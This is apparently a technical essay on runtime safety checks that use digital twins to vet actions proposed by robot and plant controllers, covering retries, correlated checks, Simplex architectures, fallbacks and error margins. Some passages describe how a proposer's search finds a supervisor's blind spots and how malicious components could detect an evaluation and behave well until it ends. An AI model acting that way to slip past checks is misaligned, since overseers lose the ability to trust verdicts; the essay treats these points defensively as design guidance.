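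Re-estimating friction, load and wear from the robot's recent movements can correct the twin, but it can also make the twin worse. If a sticking wheel made the robot stop short and the software adjusts the friction value to match, the twin's forecasts will be wrong on every floor. For this reason, *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) places validation at two points. One check during operation determines whether the model needs updating, and another tests the updated model before it is used for decisions again.

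### Missing effects and reacting people

A twin gives no warning about something it does not represent. *Contract-Based Runtime Monitoring for a Smart House Digital Twin*, by Naeem, Seceleanu and Seceleanu, describes a small model house with a temperature sensor and a fan. The twin predicts the next temperature from the three most recent readings. It has no input for whether the fan is running, so the same three readings produce the same prediction whether the fan has just started or just stopped. The predictions deviated from the measured temperature in some tests, and the paper lists the missing fan input among the reasons, along with sensor noise and limited training data.

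The same kind of omission can do more damage in a data centre. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), moving a single workload can overload a cooling circuit and force an entire rack of computers to slow down. The optimiser that plans such moves leaves out temperature transients and the time coolant flow takes to settle. The twin is meant to catch these effects, but it can do so only if its own model includes them.

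A twin may also model one quantity accurately and omit another. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports that a simulated system for sorting surgical instruments passed an average of 97.5% of its placement checks, all run in simulation with a tolerance of 6 cm. Contact forces, damage to instruments and entangled instruments each need separate evidence. A practical way to find such gaps is to list, for each harm in the hazard analysis, the quantity in the twin that would reveal it. Any harm without such a quantity needs another form of protection.

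People are harder to include because their movements depend partly on what the robot does. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that consequence engines of Winfield's type use simplifying assumptions about how people move and where they are going. These assumptions are easy to see in an experiment from *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016). Two small humanoid robots shared an arena with two buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One robot stood in for a person. The other, the assistant, could walk to either button, point at either button or do nothing, and it simulated all five options about once a second.

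The simulation assumed that the person was heading for the button most nearly in line with their direction of travel. It extrapolated the paths of the person and the assistant at their current speeds, and assumed that both would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. It also assumed that the person would go to any button the assistant pointed at. These assumptions held because the experimenters had programmed the person's stand-in to behave that way. A real person might ignore the gesture, or stop to work out what it meant.

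Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a set of possible behaviours for each person. For the hospital robot, this set could include walking on, stopping, and stepping to either side. Simulating them all multiplies the computing time and covers only the reactions in the set, so trials with people are needed to find out which reactions to include. Driving slowly and predictably near people also helps, since it gives them less reason to react suddenly.

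### Harms outside the criterion

Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment also shows what happens when a criterion leaves someone out. Their assistant scored each simulated outcome by how far the person ended up from the incorrect button, and it waved and pointed when the person headed the wrong way. When the researchers changed one line of code so that the score used the assistant's own final position instead, the assistant went to the correct button itself, whatever the person was doing. When they instead reversed the sign of the person's score, it directed the person to the wrong button. The researchers ran each situation only three times, but this conclusion does not depend on statistics. The prediction software was identical in all three versions.

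All three versions also scored only the robots' final positions, so events along the way affected the score only if they changed those positions. This hardly mattered in the laboratory, but in a hospital, a robot scored this way could brush past a patient on crutches and still receive the full score for reaching its destination.

A harm that the criterion omits is difficult to detect from the machine's own records. The verdict follows from the criterion, and the outcome matches the forecast, so alarms that compare the twin with reality will not go off. The evidence has to come from complaints, near-miss reports and people who know the building, and someone has to be responsible for using it to revise the criterion.

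### Commands that change after approval

In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, a command goes through four stages. The ordinary controller issues a request, the supervisory layer may change it, the interlocks may override it, and the equipment carries out the resulting command as far as its condition allows. A faulty hydrogen vent might open to only 20% even when both the controller and an interlock command it to open fully. If the twin simulates the request with a healthy vent, it evaluates an action that the plant cannot perform.

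Safety functions can also alter an approved action. Suppose the supervisor lets a robot cross quickly in front of a hospital bed that someone is pushing down the corridor. Halfway across, a speed limiter slows the robot, and it is still in the way when the bed arrives. The twin should therefore include the limiters and simulate the command that will reach the motors.

Some actions are safe only if several commands take effect together. Cruzes's system moves computing jobs and reroutes their network traffic at the same time, so that neither change happens without the other. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a gateway that checks each command's range, rate of change and timing, and the health of the actuator, as the last step before execution. If a command fails, the gateway blocks it and the system uses a fallback. The proposal would also require a record of every veto and fallback,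 with the versions of the models and data in use. Investigators would need this information to reproduce a bad verdict.

### How retrying finds the twin's errors

Many systems let the proposer try again after a veto, and each retry gives an unsafe action another chance to pass. In Cruzes's system, an optimiser looks for the plan with the lowest carbon and water use that satisfies its constraints. The twin then checks the plan for overheating, unstable power, network congestion and breaches of policy. If the plan fails, the optimiser adds a constraint that excludes it and solves the problem again. The loop ends when a plan passes. If the time for the cycle runs out first, the jobs stay where they are and the system alerts an operator.

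As Cruzes writes, this loop keeps unvalidated actions from ever reaching the physical infrastructure, but a plan can pass validation and still be unsafe. Cruzes evaluated the framework only with qualitative scenarios, which don't measure how often the twin would be wrong.

Suppose each unsafe proposal has an independent 1% chance of false approval. The chance that the supervisor approves at least one of 100 such proposals is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A hundred attempts in one control cycle is plausible. On the largest problems Cruzes timed, the optimiser took a median of 0.12 seconds, and a control cycle lasts at least five minutes. If the twin needed 3 seconds per check, nearly 100 plans would fit into a five-minute cycle. Vyas and Mercangöz allow at most four proposals per decision, so on the same assumption the chance of at least one false approval is about 4%.

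The hospital robot's risk calculation used a false approval rate of 1.5% per unsafe proposal. If the planner could make even four unsafe proposals per decision, the rate per decision would be 1 − 0.985⁴, or 5.9%. False approvals alone would then cause 0.000059 harmful actions an hour, almost three times the target. The safety case therefore needs the false approval rate per decision, including all retries.

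Most supervisors receive both safe and unsafe proposals, and the chance that an approved action is unsafe depends on the proportion of each. Suppose the supervisor approves 90% of safe proposals and 1% of unsafe ones. If half the proposals are safe, about 1% of approved actions are unsafe. If people surround the robot and only one proposal in 100 is safe, more than half of approved actions are unsafe, even though the supervisor's approval rates for safe and unsafe proposals are the same as before. An approval that follows a long run of vetoes therefore deserves less trust, because the vetoes suggest that most proposals are unsafe.

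These calculations assume that the checks are independent, but a deterministic twin gives the same verdict every time it simulates the same proposal from the same state. Its errors are concentrated in particular places. If the glass door is missing from the twin, the supervisor will approve every path through the door. If 1% of the unsafe movements in a random test lead through the door, the tester will record a false approval rate of 1%. In service, however, the planner searches for a short path that passes the check, and when trolleys block the other routes, the path through the door may be the only one left. The chance of a false approval is close to 100% every time this situation occurs.

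A fixed blind spot can therefore be much worse than random errors with the same average rate, because the planner's search leads to it. But it is safer if the planner can never reach the blind spot, because 100 retries then do no harm, whereas a check with random errors would eventually approve a harmful action. If a check makes random errors, the designer should not let the planner keep resubmitting the same action until it passes.

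The e-puck engine simulated about nine candidate actions per cycle and took the one with the best score. Choosing this way favours any action whose danger the twin underestimates, even without retries.

The simplest countermeasure is to cap the number of attempts, after which the system uses its fallback. In one version of Vyas and Mercangöz's system, the proposer receives plain-language feedback on its rejected plans. This feedback can help it correct a real mistake, but it can also help it find a plan that passes for the wrong reason. A final check that uses a different method and returns no details to the proposer reduces that risk. The supervisor can also simulate slight variations of an approved action and reject it if most of them fail. This catches isolated errors but not the glass door, because the neighbouring paths also lead through it.

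In Vyas and Mercangöz's tests across 20 fault scenarios, checking up to four proposals in a twin reduced plant stops to five, from nine without this check. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from its true state. The simulated plant was also paused while the agents worked, so the twin's state could not become stale. The result supports retrying with a perfect twin but does not show what happens with an imperfect one.

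### When agreement is weak evidence

The supervisor can make the same mistake as the proposer if they share a sensor, model or code. For example, a camera that misses a glass door can mislead both. Adding a second check provides little protection if it has the same weakness. Suppose two checks each approve 2% of unsafe proposals. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.04% of unsafe proposals. If half of each check's errors come from a shared source, both will approve at least 1%, which is at least 25 times as many.

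Vyas and Mercangöz tested an extreme case in which a second call to the same language model judged the first call's proposals. With GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the plant stopped in 11 of the 20 scenarios with the judge and in nine without any validation. With Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, it stopped in 15 with the judge and 13 without validation. Fixed rules reduced the stops to five with GPT-5 nano and seven with Llama. These rules checked, among other things, that the agent had authority for the action and that the evidence it cited appeared in the plant's own records.

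The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of two stops could be due to chance. They also did not measure how often the proposer and the judge made the same error, and some of the judge's failures came from rejecting useful actions. Still, the judge did not appear to help in either comparison. The fixed rules did not count the language model's own diagnosis as evidence for its proposal, a feature worth copying in other systems.

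Shared errors can be harder to recognise when the checks look different. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* points out that several later checks may accept the same wrong evidence if they all rely on one biased simulation. Naeem and colleagues trained the backup controller for their model house on data from the controller it replaces. The backup is useful if the original hardware fails, but if the original switched the fan on at the wrong temperature, the backup would learn to do the same and the two would agree. Their system also has a separately written rule that the fan must run above 30°C, which could expose the mistake in both.

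A developer can reduce the overlap in several ways, with different costs.

| Remedy | Errors it can catch | What the checks may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensing | An object that one type of sensor misses | The twin's physics and the criterion | Hardware, calibration and a rule for conflicting readings |
| Differently built second model | Coding and modelling mistakes in one twin | Sensor data, specification and training data | A second model to develop and maintain; more needless vetoes |
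| Simple hard limit | Any bad forecast that would take the machine past the limit | A sensor, if the limit uses the twin's | Lower speed or more frequent stops |

A hard limit is usually the best place to start, for the reasons functional-safety engineers give, but it can be expensive. Six of the 11 interlocks in the simulated chemical plant shut the process down, and Vyas and Mercangöz assume that each stop costs $20,000. For a machine that works around people, the next step is separate sensing, since no model can steer the machine around a person who is missing from its input.

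A second model is the hardest remedy to justify. If each of two models independently rejects 5% of safe actions, requiring both to approve rejects almost 10% of them. Two teams working from the same specification can also miss the same hazard. A second model makes most sense when the sensors are good and the main source of doubt is the physics, as with a swinging load.

### Tampering and protection

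An attacker can cause most of the same failures on purpose. False sensor data give the twin a wrong state, altered parameters make its forecasts wrong, and a compromised component may issue harmful commands or approve them. Developers can estimate the rate of accidental faults from experience, but an attacker can choose the fault and the moment that do the most damage. The safety case therefore cannot rely on a low failure rate in normal operation as evidence of security.

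Authentication lets the supervisor confirm that a message came from a particular sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. The reading can still be wrong, because a sensor that is dirty or fed a false signal will authenticate wrong values too. Plausibility checks catch some of these errors. In the model house, if the monitoring software finds that the temperature has changed by more than a set amount between readings, the system uses the twin's predicted temperature instead of the measured one.

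That test would miss a slow sensor drift, and it might reject true readings in a real emergency. A fire, for example, could raise the temperature so fast that the software would treat the true reading as a fault and replace it with a prediction of normal temperature. In a safety-critical machine, an implausible reading should trigger the fallback unless an independent sensor shows which value is right.

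To protect the twin and the criterion, the supervisor loads only files with a valid digital signature from the organisation responsible for the safety case, and it records which version produced each verdict. Parameters that the twin re-estimates during operation cannot be signed in advance, but the developer can sign the range within which they may change. The criterion needs as much protection as the model. Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing one line of code. They suggest that a robot could authenticate its rules with a secure server and shut down if authentication failed, although they doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker. A signature shows who approved the rules but doesn't show that they are good. Shutting down must also be safe, which it may not be for a robot holding a patient's arm.

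Isolation limits what a compromised proposer can do. The supervisor should run on its own processor or in strictly separated memory, accept proposals only in a fixed format, and control the only route to the motors. The agents in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant can request changes to certain settings but cannot bypass the interlocks or alter their limits. Isolation requires extra hardware and slows maintenance, because engineers can no longer update the supervisor as casually as the planner.

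### Evaluating a component before trusting it

These protections do little against a component that arrives in a legitimate update and already contains harmful behaviour. Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur (2022), in *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots*, propose predicting how such a component will behave before relying on it. In their example, two robots of different kinds are carrying a load together when an obstacle approaches. Each robot gathers data about the situation and selects simplified models of its own behaviour. A cloud service runs the models together, faster than real time, and compares the predicted manoeuvre with a set of safety claims. The robots receive the result as a range of trusted behaviour.

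Each simplified model covers a single concern, such as timing, the interaction between functions or the messages that components exchange, so it runs fast. Cioroaica and colleagues also see this simplification as a way to keep the software from detecting the evaluation, since malicious software that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended. Conventional isolation can also hide a test, but it takes a lot of computing power when the simulation has to run faster than real time.

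While the robot works, a monitor compares the commands that the component sends to other parts of the robot with the predicted sequence. The monitor does not need access to the component's internal state, so the method can work for an AI model from an outside supplier. However, a component that learns may deviate because it has improved, as Cioroaica and colleagues acknowledge. A cautious design would treat any unexplained deviation as a reason to use the fallback until someone has evaluated the new behaviour.

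The proposal depends on simplified models that match the real software. Suppliers would have to deliver these models with their components, and a dishonest or careless supplier could deliver a model that behaves better than the product. The monitor could reveal the mismatch, but only once the component had issued an unexpected command, so the robot must still be able to block that command. Cioroaica and colleagues leave the final safety decision to the robot because conditions can also change after the cloud service has made its prediction. In 2022 they were still implementing the framework and planned a qualitative feasibility study before a quantitative one. A developer who adopts the idea would need to measure how often the monitor detects a harmful deviation in time to stop it.

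## Designing the check, its horizon and its fallback

A supervisor with a perfectly accurate twin can still approve a harmful action if it checks too little of what follows. How much it must check depends partly on what the designer counts as one action, because that determines how long the machine is committed before the next check.

### What counts as one action

The action being checked can be a single motor command that lasts a fraction of a second, a planned path, or a whole task such as taking a trolley to a ward. A check on a single command uses current information but reveals little about where the command leads, while a check on a whole task has to predict the movements of people who have not yet decided where to go.

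The most useful unit for a safety check is the movement the machine will make before a new verdict can stop it. If the hospital robot receives a verdict every 0.5 seconds, one action is 0.5 seconds of movement. The action must also be specific, because a command like "Go to the lift" leaves the speed and path to another controller, which the twin would then have to simulate too.

### Why a collision-free horizon is not enough

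Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second towards a parked trolley 0.8 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second each second. The proposer suggests continuing at the same speed. The twin simulates this for 0.5 seconds, during which the robot covers 0.75 metres and hits nothing, so the supervisor approves.

The prediction is exactly right, and the robot ends up 0.05 metres from the trolley. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.56 metres. Every candidate therefore fails the next check, and even with full braking the robot hits the trolley at about 1.4 metres per second. Half a second earlier, it could have stopped 0.24 metres short of the trolley.

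In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish states that break no safety rule now from states in which the machine can also keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it cannot avoid the wall. The hospital robot can stop within a distance d if its speed is at most √(2ad), where a is its braking deceleration. This limit is 1.79 metres per second when the robot is 0.8 metres from the trolley, and 0.45 metres per second at 0.05 metres.

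A longer horizon would have caught this mistake. If the twin had simulated constant speed for 0.875 seconds, the simulated robot would have needed 1.31 metres of clear floor (0.75 for the action plus 0.56 for stopping). But the necessary horizon depends on the speed and the floor. At 3 metres per second it is 1.25 seconds, and on a slippery floor it is longer still. A long horizon at constant speed also causes needless vetoes, for example when the robot is due to slow down as it approaches its charging dock.

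The remedy is to approve an action only if a safe fallback still exists after it. The twin simulates 0.5 seconds of the proposed movement, then full braking, which takes another 0.75 seconds. The supervisor approves the movement only if the simulated robot stops before it reaches anything. With the trolley 0.8 metres away, the check fails, so the robot brakes at once and stops in time. A real criterion would also include a margin for the twin's error.

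### What must hold at the end of the simulation

The simulation has to end in a state where the machine can remain safe indefinitely. Control engineers use the term "backup set" for a set of acceptable states that the machine never leaves while a known controller is running it. The simplest case is a robot parked with its brakes on.

Agrawal and Panagou (2025) prove in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* that a short simulation is enough if the simulated path is safe and ends in a set of safe states where the backup controller can keep the machine. A 1.25-second simulation can therefore support a claim about all later times, as long as the model is right and the final state is safe. For the hospital robot, the end condition should also exclude places where it must not stop, such as across a fire exit. The safety case has to state whether a person walking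 into the stationary robot counts as harm.

The designer can shorten the simulation by working out a larger backup set in advance. The stopping formula provides such a set for straight-line motion towards fixed obstacles, so the supervisor can apply it after 0.5 seconds instead of simulating the braking. No such simple formula exists for a crane with a swinging load, so the twin has to simulate the whole recovery. Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer recovery simulations are more sensitive to noise and modelling errors.

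They also warn that a simulation tests only the instants it calculates. A robot arm moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a 0.1-second step, so its simulated fingertip can jump across a thin rail without the simulation registering a collision. Using shorter steps or allowing for the movement between them solves this.

### Simplex and Black-Box Simplex

In the classic Simplex architecture, a decision module monitors the machine and switches from the proposer to a fallback controller when continuing could soon break a safety rule. The proposer need not be verified, but engineers must prove beforehand that the fallback controller is safe and that the switch happens early enough. As Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, a standard calculation yields both the fallback controller and the switching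 rule if the machine's equations and limits are linear. No direct method exists for nonlinear machines, which include most robots and vehicles.

Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the fallback controller by checking every fallback plan during operation. On the hospital robot, one step would go as follows:

1. The proposer suggests a command, such as 0.5 seconds at the present speed.
2. A backup planner builds a sequence that starts with this command and continues with braking commands.
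3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it passes, it replaces the sequence in storage. If it fails, the module keeps the old one.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the motors and deletes it from storage. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it at every step.
5. The robot moves, measures its new state and starts again.

After a failed check, the robot carries out the rest of the last plan that passed, which here means braking. The proposer regains control as soon as one of its later commands leads to a sequence that passes. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) relies on the same principle and lets its planner produce unsafe backup paths, because the check filters them out.

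The guarantee depends on the definition of a permanently safe command sequence. A sequence is permanently safe from a given state if the machine stays within its safety limits while it executes the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, despite any disturbances within stated bounds. In a braking sequence, for example, the last command is to stay stopped.

The safety theorem requires that the machine start with a permanently safe sequence in storage and that the decision module accept only permanently safe sequences. If both conditions hold, the machine remains safe whatever the proposer and the backup planner do.

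The proof is by induction. The initial stored sequence is permanently safe by assumption. If the stored sequence is permanently safe at the beginning of any step, the module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe one. Executing the first command then leads to a safe state, and the remaining commands are permanently safe from there because they are the rest of the same plan. The next step therefore also begins with a permanently safe sequence.

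A module that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem too, and the robot would never leave its dock. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add a transparency theorem, which gives the conditions under which the proposer keeps control at every step:

- Each of its commands leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists.
- The backup planner always finds a permanently safe sequence that starts with the proposed command, if there is one.
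- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Real planners and modules will fall short of the last two conditions. The result is needless vetoes, but the safety theorem still holds.

However, both theorems describe the model. The decision module can judge permanent safety only by calculating what the machine will do, and Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate system model. They do not consider this assumption overly burdensome, because conventional control theory relies on it too, but it is the hardest one to support in a safety case based on a digital twin. If the floor is wetter than the model allows, the remaining commands no longer stop the robot in time, and the induction fails at that step. With Black-Box Simplex, the designer does not have to verify the two controllers but must still verify the decision module and the twin.

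### Simulated robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the architecture on simulated robots that started around a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. They deliberately made the proposer and the backup planner unreliable by cutting short their optimisation. In a run with seven robots, the backup planner produced an unsafe sequence at step 11, but the stored sequence kept the robots apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten sequences, yet every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

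The reported runs kept the required separation, but the study's end condition does not guarantee it. A sequence passed if the robots kept their distance throughout and, at the end, their straight-line paths no longer crossed. But a fast robot can pass less than one unit behind a slow one without their paths crossing. An assessor should check the end condition as carefully as the simulation, because the claim about all later times depends on it.

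The second study used detailed simulations of F-16 aircraft and a sounder end condition. The aircraft had to be nearly level, with the distance between every pair increasing for several seconds. If two aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, that distance never shrinks. The backup planner used neural networks that give turn advice for pairs of aircraft, which the researchers adapted to larger groups. All the aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres). The table gives the smallest separation in each scenario.

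| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes because it intervened only when the 1,500-foot limit required it. When there were 15 aircraft, they circled as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

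These results show that the architecture can produce safe behaviour from unreliable controllers when the model is accurate. The module checked each sequence against the same equations that moved the simulated vehicles, so the results do not test the model itself. The e-puck experiment suggests that a real-world trial would give worse results.

Computing time could also be a problem for the largest group. The flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system chose a new command every two seconds. If one processor simulated all 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight per decision, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A check that covered much of the crossing would need parallel processors or faster code.

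### Letting the proposer continue for longer

A check that requires a fallback after a single step can veto safe actions. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to retreat into the pocket.

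Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could still retreat safely after one more step of 0.1 seconds. Another method, gatekeeper, also considers switching to the fallback later, up to 10 seconds ahead. It is unrelated to the proof-checking gatekeepers of guaranteed safe AI. Partway along the hallway, turning back may be dangerous while carrying on to the goal is safe, and only gatekeeper can take this into account. Averaged over five trials, gatekeeper left the proposer in control for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding. Gatekeeper reached the goal, while model predictive shielding kept going back to the pocket.

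Gatekeeper's extra checks need not take longer if they run in parallel. Testing the switching times one after another took 10.9 milliseconds on average, while testing them in parallel took 1.3 milliseconds, the same as model predictive shielding.

The longer approval requires more evidence. On average, gatekeeper relied on six seconds of predicted movement before the switch, but the obstacle in its simulated hallway was predictable. A hospital robot would need to forecast people's movements six seconds ahead, which is much harder to defend. A short step followed by a controlled stop is therefore the better default. Longer approvals make sense where stopping halfway is itself dangerous, such as at a junction that emergency beds use.

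Approved plans can also help robots avoid one another. In *R3R* (2025), each robot broadcasts the trajectory it has committed to, including the fallback, and the others check their new plans against it. This addresses the mutual dodging that Blum and his co-authors foresaw. It works only among machines that exchange plans, so it does not help robots avoid pedestrians.

### Four ways to run the check

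The simplest check simulates one trajectory from the best estimate of the current state. It is fast, but a pass proves safety only if the model, the starting state and the forecast of everything else are exact.

The supervisor can instead simulate the same action many times with randomly varied friction, sensor errors and movements of people. If all N runs are safe, the designer can be 95% confident that the probability of harm is below about 3/N under the distribution that generated the variations. With 300 runs, the limit is 1%, which is weak for a robot that receives 7,200 verdicts an hour. If the e-puck engine had used all 30 of its simulations per cycle on one candidate action, the limit would have been about 10%. Sampling also does not protect against disturbances that the designer left out of the distribution.

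A reachable set contains every state that the machine could reach under any disturbance within stated bounds. If every state in the set is safe, the action is safe for all of those disturbances, including combinations that random sampling would almost never produce. Mehmood and colleagues calculated such sets for their seven robots, whose combined state has 28 variables. On a laptop, this took about 1.5 milliseconds when the starting positions and speeds were uncertain, and about 2 milliseconds when there was a new disturbance at every step.

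Those robots followed linear equations, for which the calculation takes little computation. Mehmood and colleagues consider it currently intractable for large nonlinear systems, such as the group of 15 aircraft with its 240 variables. The sets also grow with time, like the area a pedestrian might reach, so a long horizon leads to many needless vetoes.

Engineers can do much of this work before operation by calculating the largest set of states from which the machine can stay safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the check during operation then takes little computation. But *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) points out that the advance calculation scales poorly with the number of variables. With 100 grid values per variable, four variables require 100 million grid points, and eight require 10 million billion. Moving obstacles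 add more variables.

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan itself. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), an optimiser looks for a plan that stays within the limits, ends in a known safe set and begins as close as possible to the proposed command. If a plan can begin with the proposed command, the filter lets that command through. Otherwise, the machine carries out the nearest command that can begin such a plan. If the optimiser finds no plan of full length, the filter tries a shorter one. When the model is exact, a shorter plan always exists because the rest of the previous plan still stays within the limits and ends in the safe set.

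To allow for model error, the filter tightens the limits for later steps of the plan. With the settings in Wabersich and Zeilinger's example, the limits are 38% tighter at the end of a 20-step plan. The filter also avoids plans that pass through conditions where the model is too uncertain. It guarantees safety at all times with a chosen probability, provided the model's errors stay within their bounds with at least that probability. The guarantee also requires that the bounds are small enough, that the machine can correct small deviations, and that a safe plan exists at the start.

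Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The algorithm succeeded after eight attempts without breaking a limit, but broke limits when run without the filter. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution and steers the machine back to states where the filter works.

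| Method | What a pass guarantees | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Single trajectory | Safety if the model, starting state and forecasts are exact | About 1.3 ms for Kim and colleagues' hallway robot |
| Sampled disturbances | A statistical limit on harm, for the sampled distribution only | The time for one run multiplied by the number of samples |
| Reachable set | Safety under every disturbance within the bounds | 1.5 to 2 ms for 28 linear variables; often impractical for large nonlinear systems |
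| Predictive safety filter | Safety with a chosen probability, if the model's errors stay within their bounds | One optimisation per step, which can take very different times in different states |

For the hospital robot, a reachable set over the 1.25 seconds of movement and braking seems the best choice, because the horizon is short enough to keep the set small and a simple model of braking is close to linear. A detailed simulation of a single trajectory can help the proposer choose a good route, but the safety case should not depend on it.

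### When the verdict is late

Black-Box Simplex treats a late verdict as a rejection. While the robot carries out one command, the supervisor checks the next sequence, starting from where the robot will be when that command ends. If no verdict arrives by the deadline, the decision module moves on to the next stored command, and the robot brakes.

This works only if the part that stores and sends the commands keeps running when the rest of the software stops. Mehmood and colleagues suggest isolating the unverified controllers on separate hardware and setting a time limit on each calculation.

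The check may be late most often when the machine is in danger. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) timed a form of predictive control that accounts for model error while planning. It took 5.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds at worst. The long times arose when the machine had already left the region from which it could recover, because the optimiser is slow to establish that no safe plan exists. Even checking only whether a plan existed took up to 6.8 seconds, while the paper's own learned filter took at most 0.26 seconds. Developers should therefore time the check in near-collisions and impossible situations as well as in ordinary driving.

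A stored fallback also covers the case where an optimiser finishes on time but finds no solution. In simulations of a ground robot, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) recorded eight safety violations by one of the methods it compared, because the optimisation that adjusts each command had no solution.

The stored sequence can go out of date, because someone may have stepped out of a doorway since the supervisor checked it against the corridor. To remain valid for the full 1.25 seconds whatever people do, the check must allow for a person moving up to 2.5 metres, at 2 metres per second. If that causes too many vetoes, the robot can drive more slowly, which shortens its braking time. It can also keep a separate laser scanner that triggers harder braking.

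### Fallbacks for machines that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup set consists of movements it can repeat. Hobbs and colleagues give loiter circles for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft as examples. In the F-16 study, the first stored sequence had every aircraft circling in its own area. Such a pattern is permanently safe only in a model that ignores fuel use, so the end condition for a real aircraft should also require enough fuel to reach a runway. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel among the safety limits in their spacecraft example.

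Agrawal and Panagou simulated a formation of aircraft-like vehicles whose speed could not fall below 80% of the maximum. The vehicles had to avoid 24 zones in which a weapon could reach them. The fallback was to join the leader's path, which was known to avoid the zones and had taken a planner about 13 seconds to compute beforehand. With gatekeeper, no vehicle entered a zone, and the calculations for the whole flight took 3.6 seconds. Full trajectory optimisation took 303 seconds and still allowed violations. But the study did not consider collisions between the vehicles, which matter when several fall back to the same path.

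In a chemical process, closing a valve does not stop a reaction that is already under way. Suppose a reactor is at 80°C and must not exceed 120°C, and each kilogram of unreacted material would heat the contents by 2°C if the cooling failed. The reactor can then safely hold at most 20 kilograms of unreacted material, so the supervisor should approve another 5 kilograms only if the reactor holds no more than 15. Like the robot's speed, the amount of unreacted material determines how much further the process will go after the operator tries to stop it. The fallback would be to close the feed and keep stirring and cooling.

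Some machines need more than one fallback. A hospital robot that stops in front of an emergency bed creates a new hazard, so it could also keep a plan for pulling into an alcove. The supervisor would then approve an action if at least one of the two plans passed. Hobbs and colleagues favour a small number of fixed manoeuvres, as in automatic ground collision avoidance for aircraft, because engineers can verify them in advance and people nearby can learn what to expect.

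Separate fallbacks for separate hazards can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, a system that deals with the more urgent hazard first may make the aircraft climb across the boundary. A combined check can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, it costs much more to develop.

The designer also has to decide when the proposer gets control back. If this happens as soon as a check passes, the robot may alternate between braking and driving, which wears out the brakes and startles people. Each extra stop adds to the risk from needless fallbacks. The designer can instead hold the fallback until a separate condition is met, such as the path having been clear for two seconds. This delay does little harm when a robot is stationary, but an aircraft that holds a recovery manoeuvre for too long may fly into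 another hazard, so the supervisor has to keep checking while the fallback is running.

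## Measuring the twin's error and setting the safety margin

Reachable sets and predictive safety filters guarantee safety only while the model's errors stay within stated bounds. Neither method provides those bounds, so the developer has to find them by comparing the twin with the real machine, then turn them into a safety margin, the extra distance or time that the criterion requires to cover the twin's error.

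### Which errors matter

The error that matters for a verdict is the twin's error in the safety quantity, the number that the criterion tests. For the hospital robot, this is the smallest clearance between the robot and anything else until the robot has stopped. A twin that shows the corridor in photographic detail can still get this clearance wrong if it assumes the wrong braking force.

A small average error is also weak evidence of safety. If a twin is exact in 990 of 1,000 runs and overestimates the clearance by a metre in the other ten, its average error is 1 cm, but the system could injure someone in any of those ten.

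The size of an error also matters less than where it occurs. In the earlier trolley example, the twin used a braking deceleration of 2.0 metres per second squared, so it predicted a braking distance of 0.56 metres from 1.5 metres per second. If the floor allows only 1.2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.5²/(2 × 1.2) = 0.94 metres. With the 0.5 seconds of movement before braking included, the predicted stopping distance is 1.31 metres and the actual distance is 1.69 metres.

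The supervisor correctly approves the action when the nearest obstacle is 3 metres away and correctly vetoes it when the obstacle is 1 metre away. The braking error produces a false approval only when the obstacle is between 1.31 and 1.69 metres away. If the obstacle is 1.5 metres away, the robot would hit it at about 0.7 metres per second. A test programme that placed most obstacles 3 metres away would find almost no wrong verdicts, so the tests should concentrate on cases close to the decision boundary.
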